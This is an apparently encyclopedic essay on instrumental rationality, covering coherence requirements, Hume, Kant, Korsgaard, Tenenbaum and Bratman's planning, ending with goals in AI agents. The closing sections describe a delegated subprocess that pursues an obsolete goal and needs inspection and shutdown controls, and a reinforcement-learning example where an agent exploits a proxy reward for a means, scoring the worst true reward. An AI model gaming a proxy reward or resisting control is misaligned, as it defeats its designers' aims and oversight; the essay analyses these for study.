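One could answer that a person who refuses the means to her end ought to be coherent for its own sake, just as she ought not to kill. Philosophers who say this must give a reason that applies every time. Coherent people tend to do better, but that isn't such a reason, because a good habit can be useless on a particular occasion. The reason must also apply to beliefs and intentions together, even though evidence normally supports beliefs and the value of acting supports intentions.

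Jonathan Way argues that someone who intends an end keeps track of her progress and stays ready to take the means, and that this effort is wasted if she never intends a means she needs. Bratman's reason is self-governance, since a person who is set on dinner but won't intend the only means to it is failing to govern herself. Alex Worsnip holds that she has a reason, when she deliberates, to treat the incoherent combination of intending the end and not intending the means as off-limits. His explanation is that it is simply fitting to deliberate in a way that respects coherence. This provides a reason that applies every time, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who doubts that coherence matters.

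Brunero argues against all such views with the example of a professor who gains from being incoherent. As Lee tells it, Henri Liable sincerely intends to do his share of departmental work but is too incompetent to do it, so his head of department, who is good at reading people, gives his jobs to others. Henri now intends to get his new course certified and knows that he must contact some administrators to do so, but he doesn't intend to contact them. The head of department is pleased that Henri intends to get the course certified, and is less likely to give him more work because he doesn't intend to contact the administrators. If saving mental effort were the only reason to be coherent, these advantages could easily outweigh it.

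Lee replies that Henri is still open to criticism, because he violates a valid rule of reasoning, and the rule is valid whether or not breaking it benefits him. If the head of department asked about the certification, Henri could hardly answer that ignoring the administrators suits him without losing the goodwill he was hoping for. But Brunero agrees that Henri is irrational and denies that Henri therefore ought to change. That Henri would have to keep his reasons to himself doesn't settle whether he ought to.

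### A badly functioning agent, or attitudes that can't all succeed

Raz and Brunero both try to explain the fault without saying that people have a reason to be coherent. Raz locates it in how a person functions as an agent, so a good result does not show that there was no fault. If the ruler's scheme stalls because he never forms the intention to murder, the result is better than if he had been coherent, but this is luck and he deserves no credit for it. Similarly, poor eyesight is still a defect even if it keeps someone from seeing something horrible.

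Raz also denies that people have reason to remove contradictions as such. Learning that three beliefs contradict each other shows that at least one is false, but not which one, and giving up the wrong one would make things worse. In the extreme case of logical paradoxes, philosophers who can't find a solution usually keep the principles that lead to the contradiction. Similarly, the woman's incoherence alone does not show that she should buy the car or that she should give up dinner.

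The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view makes the requirement too passive. When someone points out to the woman that she will not eat unless she decides on the car, she feels pressure to do something about it, but a verdict on how well her mind is working need not call for any response.

Brunero explains the pressure by what intentions are. On his account, as Lee describes it, the function of a belief is to be true and the function of an intention is to control action, much as the liver's is to filter blood. When someone is incoherent, at least one of these attitudes must fail to serve its function. If the woman is right that she will eat only if she intends to buy the car, her intention to eat will fail, and if she eats anyway, her belief was false. Her attitude is an intention and not just a wish partly because she feels pushed towards the means when reminded of them.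 This does not imply that she has a reason to give in to the push.

Lee's main objection is that calling someone irrational criticizes her, and a person who is criticized can demand a justification. If the critic could say only that one of her attitudes will fail to serve its function, and that she has no reason to care, she could dismiss the criticism. Lee therefore argues that the person must have a reason to be coherent, since incoherence opens her to justified criticism. An opponent might compare this with etiquette, where calling someone rude doesn't prove that he has any duty to be polite. Lee answers that etiquette rests on local conventions, whereas the rules of reasoning apply to every rational being.

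That answer explains why nobody can opt out of the rules, but it doesn't show that avoiding criticism is a good enough reason to follow them, particularly for Henri, who gains more from breaking them. Lee also argues, more narrowly, that if someone is justified in intending to visit Venice and in believing that he needs a ticket, he has a reason to intend to buy one. Most writers would agree, but this argument doesn't apply to the ruler, whose end is not justified.

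Raz's remarks about paradoxes bring out a difficulty for Brunero's account. If a person can reasonably keep a set of beliefs while knowing that one of them is false, then she is not irrational merely because one of her attitudes is guaranteed to fail. Brunero needs to explain why the woman's case is worse. Perhaps it is worse because she could easily put it right.

### A fault in belief

Gilbert Harman and Setiya trace the incoherence to beliefs. They hold, roughly, that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If the woman believes that she will eat, and that she will eat only if she intends to buy the car, her beliefs entail that she intends to buy it. She does not intend to, so she must either have failed to draw an obvious conclusion or be wrong about what she intends.

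The starting assumption seems too strong, however. In an example of Bratman's, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows he tends to go on autopilot when cycling, so he doesn't believe he will stop. The argument needs a belief in success that he lacks, yet he would still be incoherent if he thought he had to intend a particular turn to get there and did not intend it.

Wallace needs only the weaker assumption that people who intend something believe it to be possible. The woman then has three beliefs:

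1. It is possible that I will eat tonight.
2. It is possible that I will eat tonight only if I intend to buy the car.
3. I do not intend to buy the car.

These three beliefs can't all be true. She can make them consistent by giving up her end, which removes the need for the first, by revising the second, or by forming the intention to buy the car, which makes the third false.

But suppose she wrongly thinks that she does intend to buy the car. Her beliefs are now consistent, although she still lacks the intention. Wallace answers that people can normally tell what they intend with a little reflection, so a lasting mistake about it would be irrational in itself. He doubts that the requirement would apply to an intention that reflection couldn't reveal. Someone with an unconscious plan to avenge a childhood slight doesn't seem irrational for taking no steps to carry it out.

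That answers the objection fairly well, but it does not show that her irrationality comes from her inconsistent beliefs. Raz points out that believing that an impossible end is possible normally does harm because people waste effort on it. An incoherent person doesn't waste this effort, because she isn't taking the steps. The false belief therefore looks more like a symptom of the trouble than its source. Wallace's assumption also fails to explain a closely related fault. Someone who intends to go to tonight's game and also intends not to go is clearly confused, but the beliefs that he may go and that he may not go are consistent.

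### Failing over years without failing at any moment

All these explanations place the fault at a particular time, so they can miss a failure like the doctoral student's. She need not work on her thesis today, because she has plenty of time and trusts herself to start tomorrow, and the same is true the next day. She may never break the requirement before it is too late, yet still have nothing to hand in after ten years.

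Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, summarises a theory that starts from actions that take time, instead of intentions or preferences at a moment. Someone is making batter because she is making a cake. She is doing both, though she may do neither continuously. She turns on the oven, checks the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. Checking the cat is not a means to making the cake, but making the cake still limits what she can do in the gaps, so she refuses when a friend phones to ask for help moving house.

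Her end is also partly open. She has not settled how good the cake must be or exactly when it must be ready, so there is no single moment after which more listening would ruin it. At each moment she prefers to keep listening, because she enjoys the programme and one more millisecond makes no difference to the cake. If she always follows that preference, she will never bake it. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality permits her to stop at many points, even though she would rather go on, and requires her to use some of these permissions, but doesn't specify which. She can therefore be irrational over the whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it.

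A maximiser would insist that there is a best moment to stop. Tenenbaum answers with a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A scientist fixes a device to a woman's body and pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting, but she can never turn it back down. She can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony, and she would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device. According to decision theory, there is a last setting at which she may stop, and going one further is irrational. Suppose that a woman with a bad back is already in as much pain as that last setting causes, and a company offers her $100,000, once only, to test a cosmetic that will increase her pain by as much as one more setting would. It seems absurd to call her irrational for accepting. Tenenbaum can treat the two women differently because only the first faces a series of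 choices that threatens her end of a fairly painless life.

The theory also fits ordinary behaviour better than moment-by-moment maximising does. A commuter who stares into space on the underground could have marked an essay, read a novel or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had higher utility, he failed to maximise. By Tenenbaum's standard he did nothing wrong, because he was going to work and he got there. But the theory doesn't tell the student whether to write today. Tenenbaum advises people who are bad at using their permissions to adopt a more definite policy, such as writing 2,000 words a week.

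Tenenbaum adds that being rational takes more than obeying the principles. In his example, two cowards set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the end but runs back to his hiding place whenever he gets near the rabbit, so he never takes the means. Shifter decides that she didn't want the Grail anyway and goes home. She is coherent, and would be even if she dropped every end that turned out to involve danger, so she doesn't violate a requirement that only forbids combinations of attitudes. Tenenbaum still thinks that she falls short of full rationality, because cowardice limits which ends she is able to pursue.

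Brunero argues that the theory misses some cases that the older requirement covers. The swimmer who intends to race tomorrow but won't register has not yet done anything towards racing, so there is no action for Tenenbaum's principles to apply to. Tenenbaum could say that forming the intention begins the action and that a gap follows, but if the swimmer never does anything else, it is hard to see what action the gap interrupts. Brunero suggests that the theory start from intentions about the future as well as from actions. That would cover the swimmer with little loss to the theory, though Tenenbaum could no longer say that rationality in pursuing ends is only a matter of how actions fit together.

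The other dispute concerns means that are sufficient but not necessary. Tenenbaum holds that people are irrational if they knowingly fail to pursue some sufficient means to an end they are pursuing. Brunero imagines Patty, who heads a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows blackmailing the dean would work but refuses on principle. Instead, she lobbies committee members and writes a detailed request, unsure whether this will succeed. She doesn't seem irrational, and she doesn't break the older requirement, because she doesn't believe she has to blackmail anyone.

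Tenenbaum answers that Patty should count as *trying* to get a hire, which is a different action from getting one, and that lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero finds this artificial, since Patty wants a logician, not an attempt to get one. He also describes a variant in which the mathematics department has offered her one of its posts and she only has to collect the paperwork, but she has an intense phobia of the mathematics building. She refuses to go and lobbies the committee instead. If being unwilling to take a sufficient means were enough to turn her end into trying, she would be as rational as in the original case, yet here her fear is plainly keeping her from getting what she wants. Brunero argues that to distinguish the two cases, a theory has to take into account whether she has good reasons for refusing.

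## Questioning the end itself

Patty's reasons for refusing to blackmail the dean affect whether she is rational, but nobody in that dispute asked whether she was right to want a logician. Many philosophers think reason can't answer that question. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that people can choose means more or less rationally, but their ends can't be rational or irrational, except with regard to how far they attain their ends. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), a dissertation attacking this view, explains that it appeals to people because it is hard to see what could support a decision except something the person already wants. If nothing else can, a person can reason about how to get what she wants, but not about what to want in the first place.

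### What "only instrumental" could mean

The Humean thesis, that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality, can mean several things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

If the claim is that intentions are incoherent only when someone refuses the means to her end, it is false. Someone who believes she ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to is incoherent, even if seeing a dentist serves none of her ends. So is someone who intends to spend Saturday in Paris and also intends to spend it in Rome, knowing that she can't do both. One could perhaps treat the second case as a refusal of means, since staying away from Rome is necessary for a Saturday in Paris, but the first case involves no such refusal.

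It could also be a claim about reasons. If the only truth about reasons is a transmission principle, there are no reasons to do anything, because the principle has nothing to transmit. The woman would have no reason to eat and therefore none to buy the car. On a more plausible version, every reason for an action is that it would help bring about something desired or valuable. This is harder to refute, but many people who stand as a funeral passes would say they do so to show respect, whether or not it brings anything about.

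Finally, it could be the claim that all deliberation is about means, so nobody can usefully think about which ultimate ends are worth having. Even on this view, ends can still be criticized. A man who wants above all to be healthy, but intends out of habit to smoke, is pursuing an end that his own strongest desire counts against.

### The man at the button

*Desire-based* theories hold that what a person has reason to do depends on what would best satisfy her strongest desires for things wanted for their own sake. *Value-based* theories hold that her reasons for ultimate ends depend on what is valuable, whether or not she wants it. The two often have the same implications, because people mostly want things worth having, but they differ in the case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to intend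 to press it, while on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends a desire-based theory by weakening its verdict. For Hubin, saying that the man has a reason to press the button means only that pressing it would promote the man's ends, and does not amount to recommending it. Hubin would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. This makes the verdict much less shocking, but Hubin accepts that the theory then no longer determines what anyone should do, all things considered.

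A value-based theory can also leave some room for desires. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, points out that it can recognise goals people have reason to pursue whether or not they want them, goals they have no reason to pursue even if they want them, and goals they have reason to pursue only if they want them. Natural examples would be feeding one's child, starting a nuclear war and collecting stamps, respectively.

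How we judge the madman also depends on what counts as a desire. On Fehige's account, something matters to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her, perhaps while she was calm, sober and undisturbed. A man who has only ever pictured the button and the flash may not want nuclear war in this sense. But if picturing the war fully would still delight him, a desire-based theory gives us grounds to object to his end only if it keeps him from something else he wants.

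### What Hume held

Although philosophers call desire-based theories Humean, Hume probably didn't hold one. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. A desire-based theory would criticise the second choice if it went against the person's strongest desires, but Hume did not.

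For Hume, reason discovers truth and falsehood. Beliefs represent the world, so they can be true or false. Passions, intentions and actions don't represent anything, so they can't be reasonable or unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who wants to reach Memphis and stays on a road he wrongly believes will take him there. Hume would call the belief unreasonable, but not the intention to stay on the road.

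This seems to put the fault in the wrong place. The driver's intentions and beliefs fit together, so he is not instrumentally irrational. Someone can also be instrumentally irrational without any false belief. In an example of John Broome's, a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only way out is through an open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Hume would have to hold either that this can't happen or that it involves no irrationality.

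Scholars disagree about whether Hume accepted any norm requiring people to take the means to their ends. He writes that a passion can be called unreasonable when we choose means insufficient for our end, which sounds like such a norm. But he soon adds that, strictly speaking, only the false judgment is unreasonable. Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram, among others, conclude that he was a sceptic about practical reason altogether, while Kieran Setiya rejects that reading. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, remarks that Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality. Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason?*, knows of no passage where Hume explicitly denies the norm, but argues that the denial follows from Hume's account of reason. Hume's correction about false judgments supports the sceptical reading.

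Finlay also thinks that Hume was right. He argues that people must be able to disobey a genuine command of reason, and that it must be clearly reasonable to expect them to obey it. No version of the norm meets both conditions. If it applies to everything a person desires, it is too demanding. Someone may value world peace while believing that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, and reason doesn't require him either to start killing or to stop valuing peace. Wallace likewise denies that people must take the means to ends they merely desire. The norm must therefore apply only to ends that a person *wills*, or is set on achieving. But if being set on an end already involves pursuing it, nobody can will an end and refuse every means to it, so nobody can disobey the norm.

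On this view, the man on the windowsill did not really will to live. That may be true of him, but it is harder to believe of everyone who fails to act because of depression, grief or distraction. People in these states often seem to keep their ends while doing nothing to achieve them.

### What Kant held

Kant distinguished two kinds of rational command. A *hypothetical imperative* prescribes an action as a means to an end, as in "if you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test". It doesn't apply to someone if the test would serve none of her ends. A *categorical imperative*, such as "if someone is drowning nearby, help", applies whatever she wants. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions".

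The qualification allows for people who fail to will the means because reason does not control their actions. But Kant also says, without the qualification, that anyone who fully wills an effect wills the action it requires. He calls this analytic, or true by the meaning of the words. It would then be impossible to will an end and fail to will the means, which is odd, because he holds that imperatives are for beings who can disobey them. Many readers therefore take him to mean that rationality *requires* a person who wills an end to will the means.

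Suppose a poisoner wills his victim's death. If the hypothetical imperative has narrow scope, it commands him to get the poison, which the categorical imperative forbids. Reason then contradicts itself, which Kant would not accept. If the hypothetical imperative has wide scope, the poisoner can comply by giving up the murder. But the requirement then applies to every rational agent regardless of her ends, which makes it look like a categorical imperative.

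### Whether a rule about means needs a rule about ends

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) disagrees with Kant's claim that hypothetical imperatives need no special discussion. She argues that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they are required to have. If she is right, nobody can accept the requirement about means and remain sceptical about every other requirement of practical reason.

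Part of her argument is a dilemma, which Hubin sets out before replying to it. If people's ends are whatever their conduct reveals, they always count as pursuing their ends, so the rule can't guide them. Hubin compares this with the king in *The Little Prince*, who checks an almanac before commanding the sun to set. If people's ends are instead what they "really" want, which may differ from what they are about to do, we have to add that they ought to pursue what they really want. That is a claim about which ends to pursue, and it doesn't follow from a rule about means.

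Hubin rejects the idea that conduct defines a person's ends, but argues that a Humean does not need it. In his example, Amelia wants above all to have a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She avoids every quarrel because she believes that harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up for herself would work. Her own end therefore counts against avoiding quarrels, and a desire-based theory can imply that she should stand up for herself.

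We can also ask why her end should give her any reason at all. Warren Quinn pressed this question by imagining a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The disposition doesn't seem to give him any reason to do so. Hubin replies that a mere disposition is not the same as valuing something, since people who tend to fall asleep in meetings don't thereby value doing so. But he grants that one can still ask why valuing something provides a reason.

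His answer draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A statute is legally valid if lawmakers made it in the way the legal system's most basic rule prescribes. That rule is neither valid nor invalid, because people simply accept it as the test of validity. Similarly, Hubin argues that an action is *rationally advisable* for Amelia if it serves what she ultimately values. He holds that her ultimate values are neither advisable nor inadvisable, so anyone who asks what makes them advisable misunderstands the word.

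This account is consistent, and it shows that a Humean can talk about reasons without first claiming that some ends are required. But it doesn't give Korsgaard everything she wants. Amelia could agree that standing up to her mother is advisable in Hubin's sense and still ask whether she must do it, just as a person can agree that a law is valid and see no reason to obey it.

Korsgaard's own answer is that to will an end is to commit oneself to achieving it, so the woman who intends to eat but refuses the only means is breaking a law she has given herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can pursue ends without seeing anything good in them. The man who hunted down a bottle of rum against his better judgment need not have prescribed rum to himself, yet he could still be incoherent about getting it. Korsgaard adds that a person *always* diverted by timidity or idleness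 would have no will of her own, only a succession of desires. That gives the woman a reason not to fail every time, but not necessarily a reason to buy the car tonight.

A related difficulty faces people who defend maximising as a purely instrumental rule. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) considers the principle that a person should satisfy her desires as fully as possible overall. Following it may mean sacrificing one desire to satisfy the rest, and a rule about means doesn't require that. Its defenders might answer that she never really wanted whatever conflicts with her overall satisfaction. That is true of someone who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and so doesn't really want to drink it, but an addict plainly does want heroin, even if it would ruin him. Decision theorists could let utilities stand for a person's final ranking, after she has settled such conflicts.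 Expected utility then helps her choose a plan, but it doesn't help her settle the conflicts.

### The tortoise who accepts every premise

Some Humeans argue that the rule about means has a special status because nobody can do without it. They rely on a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise puts two premises to Achilles:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
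- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise accepts both premises, A and B, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise insists on listing C as a third premise and still won't draw the conclusion. Adding another premise, that the conclusion must be true if A, B and C are, doesn't help either, and Achilles could go on adding premises forever. The tortoise is unwilling to draw conclusions from premises, and another premise can't change that.

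In the practical version, the woman intends to eat and believes that to do so she must intend to buy the car, but she doesn't intend to buy it, because she never applies instrumental rationality to her ends. A friend persuades her to adopt being instrumentally rational as a further end. She now believes that this end also requires her to intend to buy the car, but she still doesn't intend to, for the same reason, and adding a third end wouldn't help either.

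In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997), Peter Railton looks for reasons that don't depend on the ends a person happens to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational is asking whether it would serve her ends, so she is already relying on instrumental rationality. She can't dismiss it as just another end, because the regress shows that it isn't one. But she could think of it as a capacity and ask why she should exercise it, since people have many capacities that they would do better not to use.

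James Dreier draws the stronger conclusion that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. He bases this on the rule, as Jollimore quotes it, that if you desire something and believe a certain action will achieve it, you ought to do that action. Dreier argues that nobody could give a reason to a person who refused to reason this way, so accepting the rule is a condition of responding to reasons at all.

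The conclusion doesn't follow. A cook has to know English to use an English cookbook, but the recipes are not about English. Similarly, a person may need to be instrumentally rational to act on any reason, including a reason to keep a promise that serves none of her desires. The comparison with belief also counts against Dreier, because the evidence may give the tortoise a reason to believe the conclusion even if he never draws it. Jollimore observes that formal methods of reasoning need beliefs to work on, which must come from some other method. A rule about means likewise needs ends, and it doesn't show where they must come from.

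Brunero (2005) explains the regress without giving instrumental rationality a privileged place. Being instrumentally rational is a commitment to combining willing an end with taking the necessary means, and it can't itself be one of the things combined. A commitment to intending whatever one believes one ought to do would have the same structure, so the regress doesn't show that the commitment about means is the only one of its kind.

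### Working out what a good holiday would be

A much more ordinary case is a problem for the claim that all deliberation is about means. Suppose the woman, now well fed, has two free weeks in August and wants a good holiday. She could walk in the mountains, stay with her sister by the sea, or read at home. She can't yet ask which of these would lead to a good holiday, because she hasn't decided what would count as one. In the language of AI planning, she has no goal set to work back from. She first has to make the end definite, which philosophers call *specifying* it.

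Suppose a woman wants a good holiday and decides to go walking in the mountains. The walking looks like both a means and an end. It looks like a means because she chose it for the sake of a good holiday and would drop it if she found that she hated walking. It won't cause the good holiday, since it will be most of what the holiday consists of, but parts can count as means too, as when a pianist plays one measure of a sonata. The holiday differs from the sonata, though, because nothing settles in advance what belongs to it, as a score does for the sonata. The walking looks like an end because she wants to do it for its own sake and now buys boots and train tickets in order to do it.

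A Humean can reply that the woman choosing a holiday only had to find out what she desired, because her desires had already settled the matter. She might use Fehige's test, picturing each holiday fully and noticing which pleases her most. All her reasoning would then be about facts, including facts about herself. Korsgaard rejects this account because she thinks the purpose of deliberation is to work out what we ought to want, not to discover what we already want.

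The Humean reply fits some cases well. If the woman has forgotten how much she dislikes heat, vividly imagining the beach may be enough to make her rule it out. The reply fits less well if she wonders whether a good holiday this year ought to include her father, whom she seldom sees. She may decide that it should, although the thought of the mountains pleases her more. The Humean could add a desire to be a good daughter, but that end is as vague as a good holiday, and she would have to specify it too.

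She also can't specify her end however she likes. Two weeks of overtime at the office would not count as a good holiday, because choosing it would mean giving up the holiday. Some ways of specifying the end are therefore better than others, which suggests that she is reasoning and not just picking. This is evidence against the claim that all deliberation is about means, but weaker evidence against instrumentalism as Fehige defines it, because she never asked whether a good holiday was worth wanting.

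According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams held the opposite, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On their view, working out which train goes to the mountains is reasoning about facts, not practical reasoning. That is plausible for reading a timetable, but taking the means requires more than knowing what they are. The man on the windowsill knew that the window was his only way out, but knowing this was not enough to make him take it.

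## Dropping a means when it stops serving the end

The man on the windowsill ignored a means that would have saved him. People can also make the opposite mistake and continue with a means that no longer serves their end. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example of someone who avoids this mistake. A shopper wants chocolate, which the local supermarket sells. He plans to use his keys to open his car door, get in, and drive a mile south to the supermarket. Just after he pockets the keys, he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The keys no longer help him get chocolate, so he takes them out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza by phone.

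One new belief has cancelled a chain of subgoals. Now that he believes he has no chance of finding chocolate at the supermarket, being there has no instrumental value for him, and neither does driving there or having the keys, though he wants chocolate as much as before.

How much of the plan he should drop depends on which part of it failed. If the car had a flat battery, he would give up driving but might still walk to the supermarket. If he learned that chocolate gave him migraines, he might cancel the pizza as well. He also has to remember what each step was for. If he had meant to buy stamps on the same trip, he should keep the keys in his pocket, because the radio report removes only one of his two reasons for going.

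### Why people do not reconsider at every step

An agent's beliefs change all the time, and Michael Bratman's work on intention explains why she should not compare all her plans again whenever she learns something. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people use as starting points for further reasoning. According to his *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), such plans settle questions about the future, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Relying on such plans suits people because they have limited time and attention.

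Suppose the woman with no food decides at noon to take a taxi to the shop at six. The plan replaces the question of how to get dinner with more definite problems, such as choosing a taxi firm and writing a shopping list. It also excludes options, so when a friend suggests a film at six, she can decline without comparing the film with every possible way of getting dinner. Other people can rely on the plan too, so her sister can arrange to meet her outside the shop. If the woman reconsidered the plan every ten minutes, she could not safely make any of these arrangements.

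Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this idea into a design for AI systems with limited time to reason. Earlier programs could monitor a plan and make a new one if it failed, but they were built as if the world would not change while they replanned. In the new design, the agent's existing plans filter out incompatible options by default, and a separate component, the *filter override*, picks out the options that deserve attention anyway. The woman's filter would rule out the film, but the override should let through news that the shop had closed.

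It is hard to decide how sensitive the override should be. The taxi scored 888 points for the woman, where each point is worth $10. Suppose thinking through an alternative takes time and trouble worth 5 points. An advertisement for a taxi that is $10 cheaper could gain her only 1 point, so she should ignore it. A free dinner at her neighbour's, where she would be certain to eat, would gain her 112. An invitation would be worth looking into even if there were only a 1 in 10 chance that the neighbour meant it, since a tenth of 112 is 11.2, which is more than 5. But this calculation takes effort too, so she can't do it for every message. She needs a rough habit, such as ignoring advertisements and reading messages from neighbours, and any such habit will sometimes make her miss something good.

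### When sticking to a plan is a mistake

Suppose one of the advertisements she ignored offered a free dinner. Bratman judges cases like this at two levels. Her habit is reasonable if it has good results overall, and her failure to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. So she was not irrational to ignore the advertisement, though she was unlucky to miss the dinner.

Some moral theories similarly judge rules by their results and actions by the rules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that it is mere rule-worship to follow a rule when one can see that breaking it would be better. To avoid a similar objection, Bratman applies his two-level test only when the person does not stop to deliberate. If the woman reads the advertisement and sees that the free dinner is better, the general usefulness of ignoring advertisements no longer excuses her for taking the taxi.

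Someone deciding whether to drop a half-finished plan should ignore what they have spent and can't recover. Suppose there are no taxis, so the woman has started paying for the $3,000 car, and then a delivery service opens. She can't get her money back or sell the car, so she should compare only what each option would cost and achieve from now on. The delivery scores 847 points. If she has paid a $500 deposit, finishing the purchase will cost $2,520, including $20 for fuel, and scores 950 − 252 = 698, so she should order the delivery. If she has paid $2,500, finishing costs only $520 and scores 898, so she should buy the car. The two plans score the same when she has $1,030 left to pay, including fuel.

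Being far into a plan can therefore be a good reason to finish it, because the remaining steps may require little. But if she continues only so that the $500 she has already paid won't be wasted, she is no longer buying the car for the sake of dinner.

### How a means comes to be wanted for itself

Yudkowsky suspects that the human brain does not distinguish means from ends very clearly. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief, although people usually hold the first because of the second. He also thinks people probably don't store the whole history of how they came to value something. Someone who saved money all her life for her old age may still be saving at ninety. If she has forgotten what the money was for, nothing she learns about her old age will make her stop. Well-practised actions can also persist as habits after a person stops wanting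 their results.

Evolution can build in a desire for a means. Hunger helped human ancestors survive and have children, but hungry people want food whether or not they want children. Yudkowsky warns that not every planner needs such a desire. An agent that cared only about leaving descendants would still eat, because it could predict that starving would leave it with none. Similarly, people can open car doors to get into their cars without having a separate desire to open car doors.

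If an agent delegates a means, the delegate may also keep pursuing it after it stops serving the end. In *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, the writer plex imagines an agent that wants caffeine, settles on coffee and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea. If the subprocess plans for itself and its only goal is coffee, it will keep trying to send the agent to a coffee shop, and may even interfere with other subprocesses in its way. The agent therefore needs some way to inspect the subprocess and shut it down. Plex thinks such controls tend to make a subprocess less capable, and that it is better to have subprocesses that want to cooperate anyway.

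Commenters on *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* disagreed about whether human minds contain anything like this. Two thought that a person uses all her planning ability on one goal at a time, and that her other goals compete for her attention but have no planners of their own. Another described being torn at bedtime between wanting tomorrow to go well and wanting to stop tomorrow from coming. This could be a conflict between two planners, or one planner with two strong wishes.

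### Whether any goal is really terminal

Plex was replying to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who considers the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals confused. Ngo imagines dividing genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and terminal ones, which the others help to pass on. No genes are really terminal, but if we treat the genes for chlorophyll in plants as terminal, we can correctly predict that other genes will evolve in ways that help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes simply evolved early, and so many later genes depend on them that they are hard to replace.

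According to Ngo, human goals develop in much the same way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals themselves, which lead to further strategies. On this view, a "terminal" goal is just one that strongly influences many others and is hard to replace. Ngo also doubts that people can neatly separate gathering resources from later using them for what they value, because their values change while they gather them.

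Instrumental goals depend on beliefs. A man who eats spinach only because he thinks it is healthy will stop if he learns that it isn't, but a man who likes the taste will not. An instrumental goal can also be mistaken, because the belief behind it may be false. People can swap one instrumental goal for another while keeping the goal behind it. A writer who wants to understand something might stop writing essays about it and run experiments instead.

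These replies show that being hard to replace is different from being terminal. If the woman has arranged her job and friendships around her car, she would find it very hard to replace, but she would still give it up if a free train did everything the car did. A child, by contrast, may want a particular toy for its own sake and want a different one a few days later.

Ngo's account works better as a description of how some ends develop. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love, and people love some activities the first time they try them, with no earlier goal in view. Whether this hardening is desirable is a separate question. One reader compared goals to a company whose founders hire staff and are eventually pushed around by them. If the founders could prevent this by pressing a button, with no downside, they presumably would.

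Ngo answered a similar worry by saying that a new goal need not harm existing goals, just as a new employee need not harm existing employees. He also assumes that creating a goal always makes it terminal to some extent, just as hiring an employee always gives her some influence on the company. The example of the shopper's keys counts against this assumption, because his goal of getting into the car lasted a minute or two and vanished as soon as he heard the news. The assumption is more plausible for goals that people pursue for years, such as earning money.

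### Rewarding an agent for the means

Yudkowsky remarks that nobody stands around opening car doors all day. A machine might do so if its designers rewarded it for opening them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical *rewards*. The *reward function*, which assigns a reward to each state, should express what people want for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a program can do the worst thing possible if the function also gives a small reward to a means.

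Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The task never finishes, and the agent should earn the highest possible average reward per step. The reward at the end is M, and ε is the chance that "move" takes the agent out of the common state. The table uses M = 20 and ε = 1/100.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | After "move" | After "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Subgoal with probability 1/100, otherwise common state | Common state |
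| Subgoal | −1 | 1 | End | Subgoal |
| End | 20 | 20 | Common state | Common state |

The designers intend the agent to choose "move" every time. If it does, it waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, spends one step at the subgoal and one at the end, and starts again. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step.

Suppose the designers train the agent on the *proxy*, an imperfect reward function that gives a reward of 1 at the subgoal instead of −1. Each round now earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but going to the subgoal and choosing "stay" for ever earns 1 per step by the proxy. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can earn. Staying earns more by the proxy, even though the proxy reward is still 20 times as large at the end, because the agent can be at the subgoal all the time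 but at the end no more than about 1% of the time.

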